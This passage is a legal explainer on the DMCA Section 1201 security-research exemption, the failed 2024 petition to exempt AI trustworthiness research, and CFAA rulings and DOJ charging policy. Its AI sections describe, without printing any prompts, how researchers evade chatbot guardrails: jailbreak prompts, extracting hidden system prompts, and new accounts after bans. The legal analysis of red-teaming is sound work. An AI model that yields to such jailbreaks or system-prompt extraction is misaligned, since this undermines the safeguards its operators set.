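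The 2018 cycle removed the most awkward of these limits. Felten and Halderman asked the Office to drop the list of devices. CDT (2018) supported a broader exemption, arguing that product-by-product exemptions make little sense when harmful flaws can occur in any kind of product. A researcher who found a flaw in a new kind of device would have to wait for the next cycle, by which time "the damage will already be done." The Justice Department's computer crime section also wrote in favor of several changes.

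The Librarian abolished the list. The new rule also let researchers test computers and networks they did not own if the owner or operator agreed, which allowed tests of systems that can't be moved to a laboratory, such as a building's controls. The rule also deleted the word "controlled." Rapid7 (2018) reported that this change was meant to end arguments over what counted as controlled and to allow tests in live settings. The setting still had to be safe, so researchers still could not disable a car on a public highway.

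The 2018 rule, reproduced in the Samuelson-Glushko Technology Law & Policy Clinic's *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*, kept the condition about other laws. A researcher who broke an unrelated rule while testing a device would lose the exemption, so a minor violation could also become a copyright violation with its own damages. A company could also use a doubtful CFAA claim to threaten her under both that law and copyright law.

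In 2021, Halderman, the Center for Democracy & Technology and a policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery asked the Librarian to remove the condition that research not break other laws. The Librarian replaced it with a warning that researchers may still be liable under those laws, but breaking one no longer cancels the copyright exemption. The petitioners also asked for looser limits on the purpose of the research and the use of its findings, but did not get them.

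For the 2024 rulemaking, the Library of Congress received several petitions to renew the exemption, one comment in support and no opposition. Petitioners cited research on voting machines, smartphones and devices used by the financial industry. The Librarian renewed the text unchanged. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that the Librarian refused a separate exemption for research on AI.

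### What the current text requires

The exemption covers computer programs, but only for people whose use of them does not infringe copyright. The Federal Register text sets the remaining conditions.

| Words of the rule | What they require |
|---|---|
| "on a lawfully acquired device or machine" | The researcher, or whoever supplied the device, came by it legally. A secondhand purchase is fine and a stolen prototype is not. |
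| "with the authorization of the owner or operator" | This is the alternative for a system the researcher has not acquired. The permission comes from whoever owns or runs the computer, who may not be the maker of the software. |
| "solely for the purpose of good-faith security research" | She may not break the lock partly for another reason, such as getting a paid feature for free. |
| "testing, investigation, and/or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability" | The work must concern security. Studying whether a product is unfair or inaccurate does not clearly qualify. |
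| "in an environment designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public" | She has to plan for safety. A live setting is allowed if the precautions suit it. |
| "used primarily to promote the security or safety" | The findings must mainly serve the safety of that class of devices or their users. "Primarily" leaves room for her to earn a degree or a fee as well. |
| "not used or maintained in a manner that facilitates copyright infringement" | She should not, for example, leave an unlocked copy of the software where others can download it. |

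None of these conditions requires a university post, a license or notice to the manufacturer. The exemption also sets no deadline for reporting a flaw and does not forbid publishing it. For an independent researcher who has the device in her possession, it is much more generous than the exceptions Congress wrote in 1998.

### Where the exemption stops

The gap researchers notice most is that an exemption lifts the ban on circumvention but not the ban on trafficking in circumvention tools, and neither the Register nor the Librarian can change that. The National Research Council's *The Digital Dilemma* (2000) described the same problem with the permanent exceptions, under which supplying a tool might be illegal even when using it was legal. A researcher may therefore break the lock on an insulin pump and describe the flaw, but she takes a legal risk if she gives other researchers the program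 that broke it. Those who want to check her results may have to write their own program, and not all of them can.

The permanent exceptions are better on one point, their treatment of tools. The exception for encryption research lets a scientist share her tools with collaborators and with people who verify her work. The exception for security testing also allows tools, but its proviso is so circular that it is hard to tell what it permits.

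The exemption gives no defense under other laws or contracts, and it expires after three years unless it is renewed. Renewal has become easy, but a research program can outlast the three-year term, and a company or university planning one can't be certain what the law will be when the program ends.

### The constitutional challenge

A court victory could have made much of this procedure unnecessary. In 2016 the EFF sued the government on behalf of Green and Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an inventor. Green was writing a book about computer security that would explain how to get past certain protections. Huang had designed NeTVCR, a device for recording and altering encrypted video. He feared prosecution if he distributed its code, according to the opinion excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog.

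They argued that Section 1201 violated the First Amendment, both in general and as applied to their own plans. In 2019 a district judge rejected the general challenge but let the claims about their own plans continue. The judge later refused to block the law while the case continued.

At an appeal hearing, the government conceded that what Green planned to do would not break the law. The Free State Foundation (2022), a think tank that favors Section 1201, reported that the appeals court found he had no standing because he had no prosecution to fear. The outcome was good for Green's book but did not help anyone else. The court also ruled against Huang, whose device could have helped people pirate video.

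The general challenge returned to the D.C. Circuit, which rejected it in August 2024 in *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (2024). The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (2024) summarizes the two arguments the plaintiffs made. They said the law was overbroad because it stifled a great deal of fair use, which they regarded as protected speech. They also said the rulemaking held every three years was a prior restraint because people had to ask an official for permission before they could speak.

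According to Mondaq's *DC Circuit Rejects First Amendment Challenge to the DMCA*, the court held that Section 1201 regulates conduct, not speech, and that the Librarian of Congress may keep granting exemptions. The Association of American Publishers, which filed a brief in the case, noted that the court compared Section 1201's ban to an ordinary trespass law.

The comparison fits a person who breaks a lock to watch a film better than a researcher who has to break it to find out what she wants to publish. Because Green's personal claim failed on standing, the court never had to decide whether the government could punish such a researcher. Someone facing prosecution could still raise the point, but few researchers would volunteer to be the test case, so the rulemaking remains the practical route.

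### The 2026 renewal

The tenth cycle opened in June 2026, with petitions due on August 24. *Policy Pulse* counted four petitions to renew the security exemption. They came from Blaze and Bellovin, two of the original 2015 petitioners; Michael Specter, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech; the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software; and MEMA, a trade association of vehicle suppliers. MEMA's petition is a sign of how far the debate has moved, since carmakers opposed the exemption in 2015.

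The petitions are short but contain some evidence that the threats have not stopped. Blaze and Bellovin (2026) state in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* that in the past three years copyright holders have continued to threaten one of them with lawsuits over research on voting systems. They also know of software makers who threatened journalists for reporting on security research. They add that the exemption protects the Voting Village, an annual event at DEF CON where participants look for flaws in voting machines.

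In his own *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, Specter (2026) cites Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas's 2026 study of researchers' experiences with legal risk, which found that the DMCA was still a concern. He also cites a dataset he helped compile, which traces consumer protection cases to flaws that independent researchers found.

These are sworn statements by people with an interest in the outcome, and they name no company. Even so, they suggest that the exemption has never stopped anyone from sending a threatening letter, though it does give the researcher's lawyer a good answer to one.

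The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Freedom for Hacking!!1* (2026) concedes that people often see renewals as "tedious and unglamorous," but the current round has gone smoothly. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) records that on October 28 the Office announced it had reviewed forty-three renewal petitions and that the Register intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. Opponents of that exemption failed to stop its renewal in 2024, but this time they met the test of meaningful opposition, so its supporters must make their case from the beginning.

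The Office is considering that exemption together with the requests for new and expanded ones, in ten classes. Supporters' comments are due on December 7, 2026, opponents' on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22. The existing security exemption does not have to go through those rounds of comments. If the Librarian follows the Register's recommendation, the security exemption will run in its present form from October 2027 to October 2030.

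## The request for a copyright exemption for AI research

In the summer of 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office for a new exemption that would let researchers bypass access controls on "copyrighted generative AI models, solely for the purpose of researching biases." The Office considered his request separately, as Class 4. The Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024. The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, had concluded that what AI researchers described doing was probably not circumvention, so an exemption from the ban on circumvention would not help them.

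### From bias to trustworthiness

Weiss proposed no wording, filed nothing in the first round of comments and did not speak at the hearing. Other people made the case for the exemption. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and the policy firm OpenPolicy supported him in the first round but asked for a much broader exemption than he had, one that would cover every kind of harmful output. The council and OpenPolicy also wanted it to cover AI systems that don't generate text or images, such as facial recognition.

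The council drafted an exemption for "good-faith AI alignment research." In March 2024, a group of academics from MIT, Princeton and Stanford joined the proceeding. They preferred "trustworthiness" to "alignment" because it was more common and more broadly defined, and the council changed its draft. Weiss endorsed the larger request, which by then included research on copyright infringement, synthetic content and sexual imagery.

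*Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a memo by the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers about a meeting with the Copyright Office that August, contains the final draft of the proposed exemption. It would have let people bypass locks on computer programs solely to test an AI system in good faith for "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs." Most of the conditions came from the security research exemption, with trustworthiness in place of security.

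The drafters also copied the requirement that the researcher use a lawfully acquired device or have permission from the computer's owner or operator. That condition makes sense for a router, but it nearly defeats the purpose of the exemption for a chatbot on a company's servers. Researchers without the company's permission would not qualify, and those with it would hardly need an exemption.

Supporters of the exemption cited studies of the kind they wanted to protect. In these studies, researchers read a platform's content policy and tested whether the model would produce material that broke it. They examined how the safeguards worked, designed prompts to get around them, and published the results. To limit the risk of harm, some researchers shortened or redacted the worst outputs, or printed only a few examples.

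### The obstacles researchers described

At the hearing, transcribed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), the Office's lawyers asked supporters which works, locks and methods of circumvention they had in mind. Harley Geiger, founder of the Hacking Policy Council, said the works were the user interface, the code that drives the algorithm, and the interfaces through which other software connects to it.

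Geiger named three kinds of lock:

- **Account requirements.** Users must register and log in, and the company can suspend them.
- **Rate limits.** The company caps how many requests a user may send in a given time.
- **Guardrails.** Filters and training keep the model from giving answers the company doesn't want.

He then described a researcher who is testing an AI system for discrimination when the company notices and suspends her account. She opens another, although the terms of service allow only one per person. She needs a new username and password, probably a new email address, and perhaps a new credit card and internet address. Geiger called this circumvention of the suspension. Amit Elazari of OpenPolicy added the example of "sock puppeting," which terms of service can also forbid. In sock puppeting, auditors create several users with different characteristics to see whether a system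 treats them differently.

Supporters had to be careful about terms of service because Section 1201 protects locks, not contracts. In their August memo, the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers agreed that the terms were not themselves a lock, but argued that a company that catches someone breaking its terms often responds with one, such as a suspension. As a fallback, they said that if the Office thought none of these measures counted under the statute, they would welcome it saying so explicitly.

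### The opponents' case

The petition's opponents were ACT, a trade group for app developers; the organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs; and Joint Creators II, which represented the film, music, video game and news industries. No AI developer opposed the petition in its own name.

The opponents' best argument was that nobody had identified a digital lock that researchers needed to break. David Taylor, who spoke for the DVD licensing body, said the only way he knew to circumvent a password was a brute force attack, in which a machine tries one password after another. He had read the supporters' comments and found no sign that they planned one. In the opponents' view, the obstacle to the research was the companies' terms of use, which the Office had no power to change.

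Opponents also objected that the draft was too broad because it covered programs on any device "on which an AI system operates." Steven Englund, representing Joint Creators II, said this could include video games with AI features, or the login systems of Spotify and Netflix, which use AI for recommendations. He was right about the wording, although none of the supporters had expressed interest in bypassing Netflix's access controls. Joint Creators II also argued that AI law was still developing and that supporters should not use the rulemaking as "a back-door mechanism to create new law."

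Morgan Reed of ACT said that a company can't distinguish a researcher who hasn't contacted it from a malicious hacker, so blocking that person's credit card and email address is good security. He asked whether supporters wanted to forbid such blocking or only to avoid being sued under copyright law. Geiger replied that no Section 1201 exemption stops a company from suspending accounts, and that the proposed one wouldn't either. This answered Reed's concern, but it also exposed the weakness of the request, since the researcher in Geiger's own example would still have lost her account.

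### Support from inside the government

The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to the Office two days before the hearing. It said research on harmful AI outputs is like security research in that neither aims at infringement or results in it, and that the Office should exempt both. It thought the existing exemption already covered much research on the security of AI models but might not cover work "that falls outside of 'security' concerns." It recommended that the Office clarify or amend the text.

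Senator Mark Warner wrote in May 2024 to suggest expanding the existing exemption to cover safety flaws, including bias and other harmful outputs, as well as security flaws. He also wanted any exemption to include clear indicators of good faith.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gave the most detailed support. In its letter to the U.S. Copyright Office that September, it recommended an exemption without the troublesome condition about ownership or permission. But it agreed with the opponents about most of the supposed locks. NTIA reasoned that if opening a second account after a suspension were circumvention, users of any online service who did so would be liable under Section 1201, possibly criminally. It urged the Office to say clearly that such users were not liable.

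NTIA thought the ban did cover one technique, which is using a jailbreak prompt to extract a model's system prompt. A system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that AI companies often give a model and train it not to reveal. Copyright could protect those instructions, so NTIA reasoned that a researcher who extracts them this way has circumvented a lock on a protected work. On that basis, it concluded that supporters of the exemption had proved enough. It also rejected the argument that user agreements were the real obstacle, because violating Section 1201 may carry a larger penalty than breaking an agreement, and researchers could reasonably fear that penalty.

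### Where the request failed

Perlmutter first narrowed the class to fit the evidence. According to her U.S. Copyright Office recommendation, supporters had documented research on generative AI that companies offered as an online service, such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. They had no examples of obstructed research on televisions, phones or models that researchers ran themselves. She therefore considered only programs that are part of generative AI systems, and only online services whose operators had not given permission, which removed the concern about DVD players. She accepted the broad purpose of trustworthiness research.

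Perlmutter then agreed with supporters on two points. She thought copyright probably protected at least some of the programs that make up an AI service, although it was unclear whether copyright protected the models themselves or whether a chatbot's users ever access the model directly. She also thought the research was probably fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. She doubted that the researchers had infringed at all, but thought that if they had, all four factors that courts weigh would favor them: the purpose of the research, the functional nature of the programs, the small amount of copying and the lack of harm to the market.

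The request failed because its supporters did not show that Section 1201 was preventing the research. Perlmutter found that the section's ban probably did not apply to how researchers dealt with any of the three kinds of lock.

A login system is clearly an access control, and Perlmutter said that hacking one could violate Section 1201. But the researchers described in the record logged in with valid credentials. Most district courts have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even if the user has no permission to use them, because the login system worked as designed and let the person in. The same reasoning applies to a new account opened after a ban. Perlmutter added that she was not endorsing the conduct, only concluding that Section 1201 does not cover it.

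A rate limit restricts how often users can send requests, but it doesn't require them to do anything to gain access, as an access control must. Supporters said researchers got past rate limits by making their software wait longer between requests. Perlmutter considered that closer to obeying the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it. Supporters also mentioned changing internet addresses. There was little evidence on this, but she cited a court that had rejected a Section 1201 claim over a block on traffic from certain providers, because visitors could still reach the site through other providers.

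Perlmutter sorted guardrails into three kinds: separate filters that screen prompts or answers, hidden instructions that guide the model, and training that makes it less likely to produce harmful text. None of them works like a password, because an almost endless variety of prompts gets through, and some forbidden content gets through even when the user isn't trying to evade the filter. In one study in the record, OpenAI's filters missed 60 percent of phishing-related content when nobody was attacking them. Perlmutter also found that a jailbreak prompt is not circumvention. It defeats the guardrail's purpose, but the guardrail stays on and the system processes the prompt like any other.

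Perlmutter's conclusion about guardrails is less secure than her conclusion about accounts. Several courts had already ruled on borrowed passwords, but she cited no decision on whether a chatbot's refusal counts as an access control. Circumvention includes avoiding or bypassing a measure, so a plaintiff could argue that a jailbreak qualifies. She answers that a measure must first control access to a work, and guardrails mostly control what the model will say.

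| What the researcher does | Perlmutter's view | NTIA's view |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a new account after a ban, or breaks the terms from a valid account | Not circumvention | Not circumvention |
| Waits between requests, or changes internet addresses, to deal with a rate limit | Probably not circumvention | Probably not circumvention |
| Uses jailbreak prompts | Probably not circumvention | Sometimes circumvention, for example when the prompt extracts hidden instructions |
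| Trains a model further in a way that weakens its safeguards | A claim would face several difficulties | No separate view |
| Hacks the login system | Could violate Section 1201 | Could violate Section 1201 |

### Who controls the platform

Even if some of this conduct were circumvention, Perlmutter doubted that an exemption would help much. The academics had said that AI companies can make research harder by refusing to sell more usage, retiring or altering a model in the middle of a study, withholding technical outputs that were once available, and keeping secret which model a product is using. Section 1201 does not govern these practices, so companies could continue them even if the Librarian granted the exemption.

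She supported the point by quoting the researchers, who had written that the risk of losing an account "by itself may dissuade researchers." Longpre and colleagues had also acknowledged, in the paper that supporters relied on most, that legal safe harbors do not prevent account suspensions.

Supporters could fairly reply that an exemption would still help, because someone who faces both a closed account and a lawsuit would be better off without the lawsuit. The Office had accepted a similar argument in 2021, when it dropped the condition that security research break no other law. But the argument only works if Section 1201 is a real threat, and Perlmutter had just found that it probably wasn't.

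### What the evidence lacked

Supporters offered two main examples of obstructed research. One was *Masterkey*, a study of jailbreak prompts. It included only a small experiment on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. Perlmutter accepted this as some evidence that accounts and rate limits hinder research. But the researchers never said they would have evaded Baidu's controls if the law had allowed it. They had also tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble.

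The other example involved Midjourney, which banned the artist Reid Southen after he reported that it readily produced copyrighted images. He opened two more accounts to finish his work with the scientist Gary Marcus, and Midjourney banned those too, without refunding the subscriptions. The company then added a warning for anyone who cost it money by knowingly infringing, which the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers quoted: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

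That threat had little bearing on this proceeding, though it sounds serious. Perlmutter noted that Southen had completed the project. The company had not accused him of violating Section 1201, and in its new terms it threatened people who infringe copyrights, not people who open extra accounts.

Supporters also described a general chilling effect and submitted the March 2024 open letter asking for a safe harbor. They pointed out that the Office had never required proof of lawsuits or threatening letters for related exemptions. Perlmutter agreed that such proof wasn't always necessary, but she gave its absence more weight here because she saw no "objective basis for fearing section 1201 liability" and supporters could not name any project that anyone had abandoned because of the ban.

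NTIA looked at the same statements and found them sufficient. The agencies disagreed about how much weight to give a fear that may rest on a misreading of the law. Perlmutter had the better argument on the statutory question, since lifting a ban can't help people it never covered. She was also concerned that exempting researchers who open second accounts would imply that everyone else who does so is breaking the law.

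As an alternative, NTIA had suggested that the Office interpret the existing security exemption to include some trustworthiness research, reasoning that a biased or harmful output might itself be a security flaw. Perlmutter declined. Nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption, and the evidence might not have supported expanding it. The exemption also required a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission, which would have excluded most of the researchers.

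She was also wary of dropping that requirement from a new exemption. Earlier exemptions covered works and devices that people had lawful access to, but this one would mostly have applied to other people's servers, where every prompt costs the company money to process. Perlmutter said that she would have to consider the risk of abuse and the effect on companies' ability to offer free or cheap services. Any future petition will face the same problem, because the requirement would make an exemption useless for chatbots, and no earlier exemption has omitted it.

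### Why she pointed to Congress

Perlmutter called the research valuable and said the denial was not a judgment on its merits. The Librarian can lift only the ban on circumvention, and only with proof that the ban is doing harm. Congress has no such limits and could protect researchers from liability under other laws or write a permanent exemption. Perlmutter suggested that Congress might wish to act and that other agencies might have authority to help, though she did not say which agencies or how. She also invited supporters to return in the next cycle with evidence about Section 1201 itself.

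The Librarian adopted all her recommendations. IPWatchdog reported that when a reporter asked whether holding the procedure every three years was an efficient long-term approach, Wilson, an Office official, said it had become more streamlined, but that "we do invite Congress to consider permanent exemptions."

### What supporters gained

Supporters did not get the exemption, but they did get their fallback request, a statement from the Office on whether account rules, rate limits and guardrails fell under Section 1201. Perlmutter explained at length that, on the evidence before her, they probably did not. A researcher who receives a letter accusing her of violating the ban by writing jailbreak prompts can now cite that analysis in her reply.

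In some ways, Perlmutter's reading of the law is more useful than the exemption would have been. It has no expiry date and applies to anyone with a valid account, researcher or not, whereas the exemption would have expired after three years and protected only people who met its conditions.

The Register's opinion about what counts as circumvention offers weaker protection in court than an exemption would have. A judge would have had to apply an exemption, but doesn't have to follow the opinion in a private suit. Perlmutter also hedged the opinion, writing repeatedly of what was likely "on this record," which she described as thin in several places.

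The legal status of some techniques remains doubtful even on Perlmutter's account. She thought that prompts containing strings of seemingly random text came closest to traditional circumvention, although even these might not qualify. Federal agencies disagree about extracting a system prompt, with one siding with the researcher and another considering it probable circumvention. Perlmutter's analysis of guardrails also concerned online services, so it offers little guidance on AI built into a phone or a car, where the manufacturer may have encrypted the software. The existing security exemption would help someone looking for a security flaw in such a device, but it might not help someone testing whether the device's voice assistant understands some accents worse than others.

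### The 2027 cycle

Supporters could have renewed the request for AI research in the cycle that opened in June 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of that cycle does not show whether anyone did, because it gives the subject of only one of the ten numbered classes, Class 8 on repair.

If one of the ten proposed classes covers AI research, supporters' evidence is due on December 7, 2026, opponents' on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22. Each long comment may run to twenty-five pages, plus exhibits. The most useful exhibit for an AI proposal would document a specific project that researchers gave up because of Section 1201, or a company's threat to sue under it. The 2024 record contained neither. If none of the classes covers AI research, the next regular opportunity to request an exemption will come in 2029.

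## United States computer crime law and good-faith research

The CFAA has no exception for research. A researcher charged under it can't defend herself by proving that she only wanted to get a flaw fixed, and the copyright exemption doesn't help her because it covers a different offense. Her protection comes from judges, who have read the law more narrowly since 2020, and from federal prosecutors, who have agreed not to enforce some of what it still prohibits.

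### The two access offenses

The offense that worries researchers most is intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization," or in a way that "exceeds authorized access," and obtaining information from it. A person acts "without authorization" if she has no right to use the computer, and "exceeds authorized access" if she has that right but obtains or alters information on the computer that she is not entitled to. Congress never defined "authorization." A basic violation is a misdemeanor punishable by up to one year in prison. It becomes a felony punishable by up to five years if the offender acted for financial gain or to further another crime or civil wrong, or if the information was worth more than $5,000.

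For years prosecutors and companies filled the gap with contract law. They argued that a website's owner allows access only to people who obey its terms of service, so a user who breaks the terms is there without permission. Under that theory, a company could create a new federal crime by changing its terms of service, which few users read.

In 2008, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles argued that Lori Drew, a Missouri woman, had violated the CFAA by breaking MySpace's terms, which required truthful information. Drew had helped create a fake profile to deceive a thirteen-year-old neighbor, Megan Meier, who later killed herself. A jury convicted Drew of misdemeanors under the CFAA, but the judge set the verdict aside in 2009. He found the prosecutors' theory unconstitutionally vague because it would make a criminal of anyone who knowingly broke a website's terms.

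Private plaintiffs can sue under the same two phrases if they can show a qualifying harm, such as a $5,000 loss. So when a court decides in a criminal case what authorization means, it also changes which lawsuits a company can credibly threaten.

### Two prosecutions and a failed bill

In June 2010 Andrew Auernheimer and Daniel Spitler found that AT&T's website revealed an iPad owner's email address to anyone who sent it the serial number of the device's SIM card. Spitler wrote a program that guessed the numbers and collected about 114,000 addresses, and Auernheimer gave them to the news site Gawker. A jury in New Jersey convicted Auernheimer in 2012, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison.

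An appeals court threw out Auernheimer's conviction in April 2014, after he had served about a year, because prosecutors had wrongly brought the case in New Jersey, where neither the men nor AT&T's servers had been. The judges noted in a footnote that the trial had produced no evidence of a breached password gate, but they didn't decide whether collecting the addresses was a federal crime. Auernheimer was an awkward person for researchers to support because he was already notorious as an Internet troll and had taken the data to the press.

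In late 2010 Aaron Swartz, a programmer who campaigned for free access to research, began using MIT's network to download millions of articles from JSTOR, an archive of academic journals. Visitors to MIT were allowed to read JSTOR but not to copy it in bulk. When JSTOR and MIT blocked his laptop, he changed its network addresses, and he later connected it directly to the network in a wiring closet. Prosecutors eventually charged him with thirteen felonies, eleven of them under the CFAA, although he hadn't been testing security. He killed himself in January 2013, before the trial.

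That June, Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Ron Wyden introduced Aaron's Law. The bill would have removed "exceeds authorized access" from the statute and limited the remaining offense to people who knowingly got around a technological or physical barrier. Breaking a website's terms would clearly not have been a crime under the amended statute. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2015, but neither version got out of committee.

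The Justice Department also wanted to amend the CFAA, but the changes it sought were largely the opposite of what reformers wanted. The Obama administration's proposal of January 2015 would have raised some penalties and kept it a crime for insiders to misuse information they were allowed to see. The department repeated its request for "targeted updates" in *Department Releases Intake and Charging Policy for Computer Crime Matters*, a 2016 blog post. Congress passed neither the department's changes nor the reformers'.

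Leonard Bailey, who headed the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's Criminal Division before he retired, concluded in a 2026 talk at the BSides Las Vegas hacker conference that the CFAA is unlikely to change any time soon because Congress is broken (Whittaker, 2026, *The top highlights from Black Hat, Def Con, and BSides Las Vegas*).

### What the courts changed

The first important ruling for researchers came from a lawsuit over plans to study discrimination. In 2016 Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan and several other plaintiffs, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), sued the government. Some of them planned to create fictitious job seekers and employers on hiring websites to see whether the sites' algorithms treated people differently by race or sex. The sites' terms forbade false information, and the researchers feared prosecution for violating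 them.

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Judge John Bates of the federal district court in Washington held that breaking a public website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA's access provisions. He pointed out that terms are long and change often, and that making it a crime to break them would let private companies decide what is criminal. Since the plaintiffs' research was not a crime under the CFAA, he dismissed the case without deciding whether the First Amendment protected that research.

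The ruling is the AI-relevant precedent closest to the work of someone who tests a chatbot for bias. But it is one district judge's opinion, which binds no other court, and Bates noted that breaking the terms might still have consequences in a civil suit. The Intercept (2016), whose publisher was one of the plaintiffs, reported that the case also led the Justice Department to release its 2014 charging guidelines for the first time.

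In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court adopted much of the same reasoning for the whole country. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a law enforcement database. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding authorized access, and the Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three.

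Justice Amy Coney Barrett described authorization as a "gates-up-or-down" question of whether a person may enter a computer, or an area within it such as a file, folder or database. If she may, her purpose doesn't matter. The majority thought the government's reading would have made criminals of people who break a workplace rule by reading the news on an office computer. Foley & Lardner's *New DOJ CFAA Enforcement Policy Offers Solace* notes the Court's worry about penalties for "commonplace computer activity."

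In a footnote, the Court's majority declined to decide whether only technical limits on access matter or whether limits in contracts and policies do too. A company can therefore still argue that its terms close off part of its system, as long as they forbid access to that part and not merely certain uses of it.

The Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California and other western states, applied the test to scraping, the automated collection of web pages. hiQ Labs collected public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might quit. LinkedIn told it to stop and tried to block it, and hiQ sued. In 2022 the court upheld a preliminary injunction for hiQ. It found a serious question whether anyone can access a page "without authorization" when no gate, such as a password or other permission requirement, keeps the public out.

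hiQ lost anyway. Later that year a district judge ruled that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and it settled with a judgment against it for $500,000. The injunction also stopped short of a final ruling on the CFAA, and it concerned pages that anyone could read. Most commercial AI models sit behind accounts, so a researcher testing one would gain less from the ruling than someone studying public profiles.

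### How the charging policy came about

In a policy published on May 19, 2022, eleven months after *Van Buren*, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security researchers. *How Hackers Helped the DOJ Protect Security Researchers* (disclose.io, 2026) summarizes Bailey's 2026 talk, which gave an inside account of the policy.

Bailey said the policy had "many, many parents." He began its history with the Swartz prosecution, when researchers and prosecutors hardly spoke to each other. Their first meetings ended in what he called a kumbaya moment, in which people felt heard but nothing changed. The two groups then spent months on weekly phone calls about where research ends and crime begins, and cooperated on the copyright exemption.

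He was one of them, and disclose.io campaigns for such policies, so the account may overstate the role of conversation. *Van Buren* had already ruled out many of the cases that prosecutors were promising not to bring, so the department gave up less by making the promise. But the instruction on research goes further than the ruling, because it also covers people who did enter parts of a computer that were off limits to them. No court had required the department to stop prosecuting those people.

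### What the policy requires of prosecutors

The full text, the Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, is a section of the manual for federal prosecutors that limits when they may charge either access offense. They may charge access without authorization only if nobody with the power to permit the access had permitted it under any circumstances, and the defendant knew the facts that made it unauthorized.

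A charge of exceeding authorized access requires that code or configuration divide the computer into areas, such as user accounts, and that the defendant entered an area entirely closed to her. A contract can't create this division, but it can make clear that she may never enter a particular area. These requirements partly answer the question that *Van Buren* left open, but only for federal prosecutors.

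Prosecutors also may not argue that a user's permission ended automatically when she broke the terms. The department's examples include creating fictional accounts on hiring websites, as the *Sandvig* plaintiffs had proposed to do.

The Justice Department took its definition of good-faith security research from the Register of Copyrights' 2021 recommendation on the Section 1201 exemption, so researchers don't have to satisfy two definitions. The definition is limited to "a security flaw or vulnerability," wording that was not written with chatbots in mind. The department did not adopt the exemption's separate requirement of a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission, so its policy can cover uninvited testing.

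The definition requires that access be "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction, so it excludes anyone who also has another purpose. The policy also applies only to charges under the CFAA. Prosecutors also charged Swartz with wire fraud, which the policy does not cover.

A researcher who meets every condition still can't enforce the policy in court. It is written to guide government lawyers and, by its own terms, "may not be relied upon to create a right or benefit" there. Its safeguards are internal to the department. Prosecutors must consult the computer crime section before charging anyone under the CFAA, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General before going against the section's advice. If the charge is exceeding authorized access, they need the Deputy Attorney General's approval to go against that advice.

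These checks apply to the decision to charge, and by then agents may have searched a researcher's home and taken her computers to find out whether she was acting in good faith.

### Efforts to extend it to AI

In an April 2024 letter, *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA*, HackerOne asked the Justice Department to extend its charging policy explicitly to good-faith AI red teaming for harms other than security flaws. The policy would still have excluded extortion and taking large volumes of data.

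The department responded with a more modest plan in October 2024, when Nicole Argentieri, then head of the Criminal Division, announced plans to update its 2017 framework for vulnerability disclosure programs, which helps organizations write rules for outside testers. According to Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming*, she invited researchers and companies to raise concerns about how criminal statutes might apply to good-faith AI red teaming. The Department of Justice's *Readout of the Criminal Division's Symposium on Artificial Intelligence* confirms the plan. No revised framework seems to have appeared, and a framework for companies would not have bound prosecutors anyway.

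The charging policy has not changed. Its text is dated May 2022, and *Policy Pulse* found it still in force in February 2026, with no legislation to reinforce it.

### Four things a tester might do

Suppose a researcher has an ordinary account with a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers. Her only agreement with the company is the terms she accepted when she signed up.

| What she does | Likely position under the CFAA | What the charging policy adds |
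|---|---|---|
| Types prompts that the terms forbid | Probably lawful, with some doubt about jailbreaks | Breaking a public service's terms is not enough for a charge |
| Opens a second account after a ban | Unsettled | A pseudonym is not enough for a charge, but ignoring an explicit written revocation may be |
| Gets the chatbot to give her another user's data | Probably unlawful if she intends it | Prosecutors should decline if it is good-faith security research |
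| Uses the chatbot to reach a company server that is closed to users | Unlawful without permission | The same |

**Prompting against the terms.** The company gave the researcher an account so that she could send prompts, and under *Van Buren* it doesn't matter if the company dislikes her purpose. Whether jailbreak prompts are authorized is less certain. Before he retired, Bailey called the question unsettled because it is hard to say that someone lacks authorization to give commands to a computer designed to take them.

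A company could answer that its safety filter is a gate, but the Court's gates close off places where information is already stored, and a filter mostly stops a model from composing text that didn't exist on the computer before the user asked for it. A jailbreak meant to extract a system prompt comes closer to violating the CFAA, because the prompt is stored there and the company has tried to keep users from reading it. The weakness of the safeguard would be no defense, because prosecutors don't have to show that a barrier was impenetrable. Deliberately crashing the service would raise a separate CFAA offense, which covers damage to computers.

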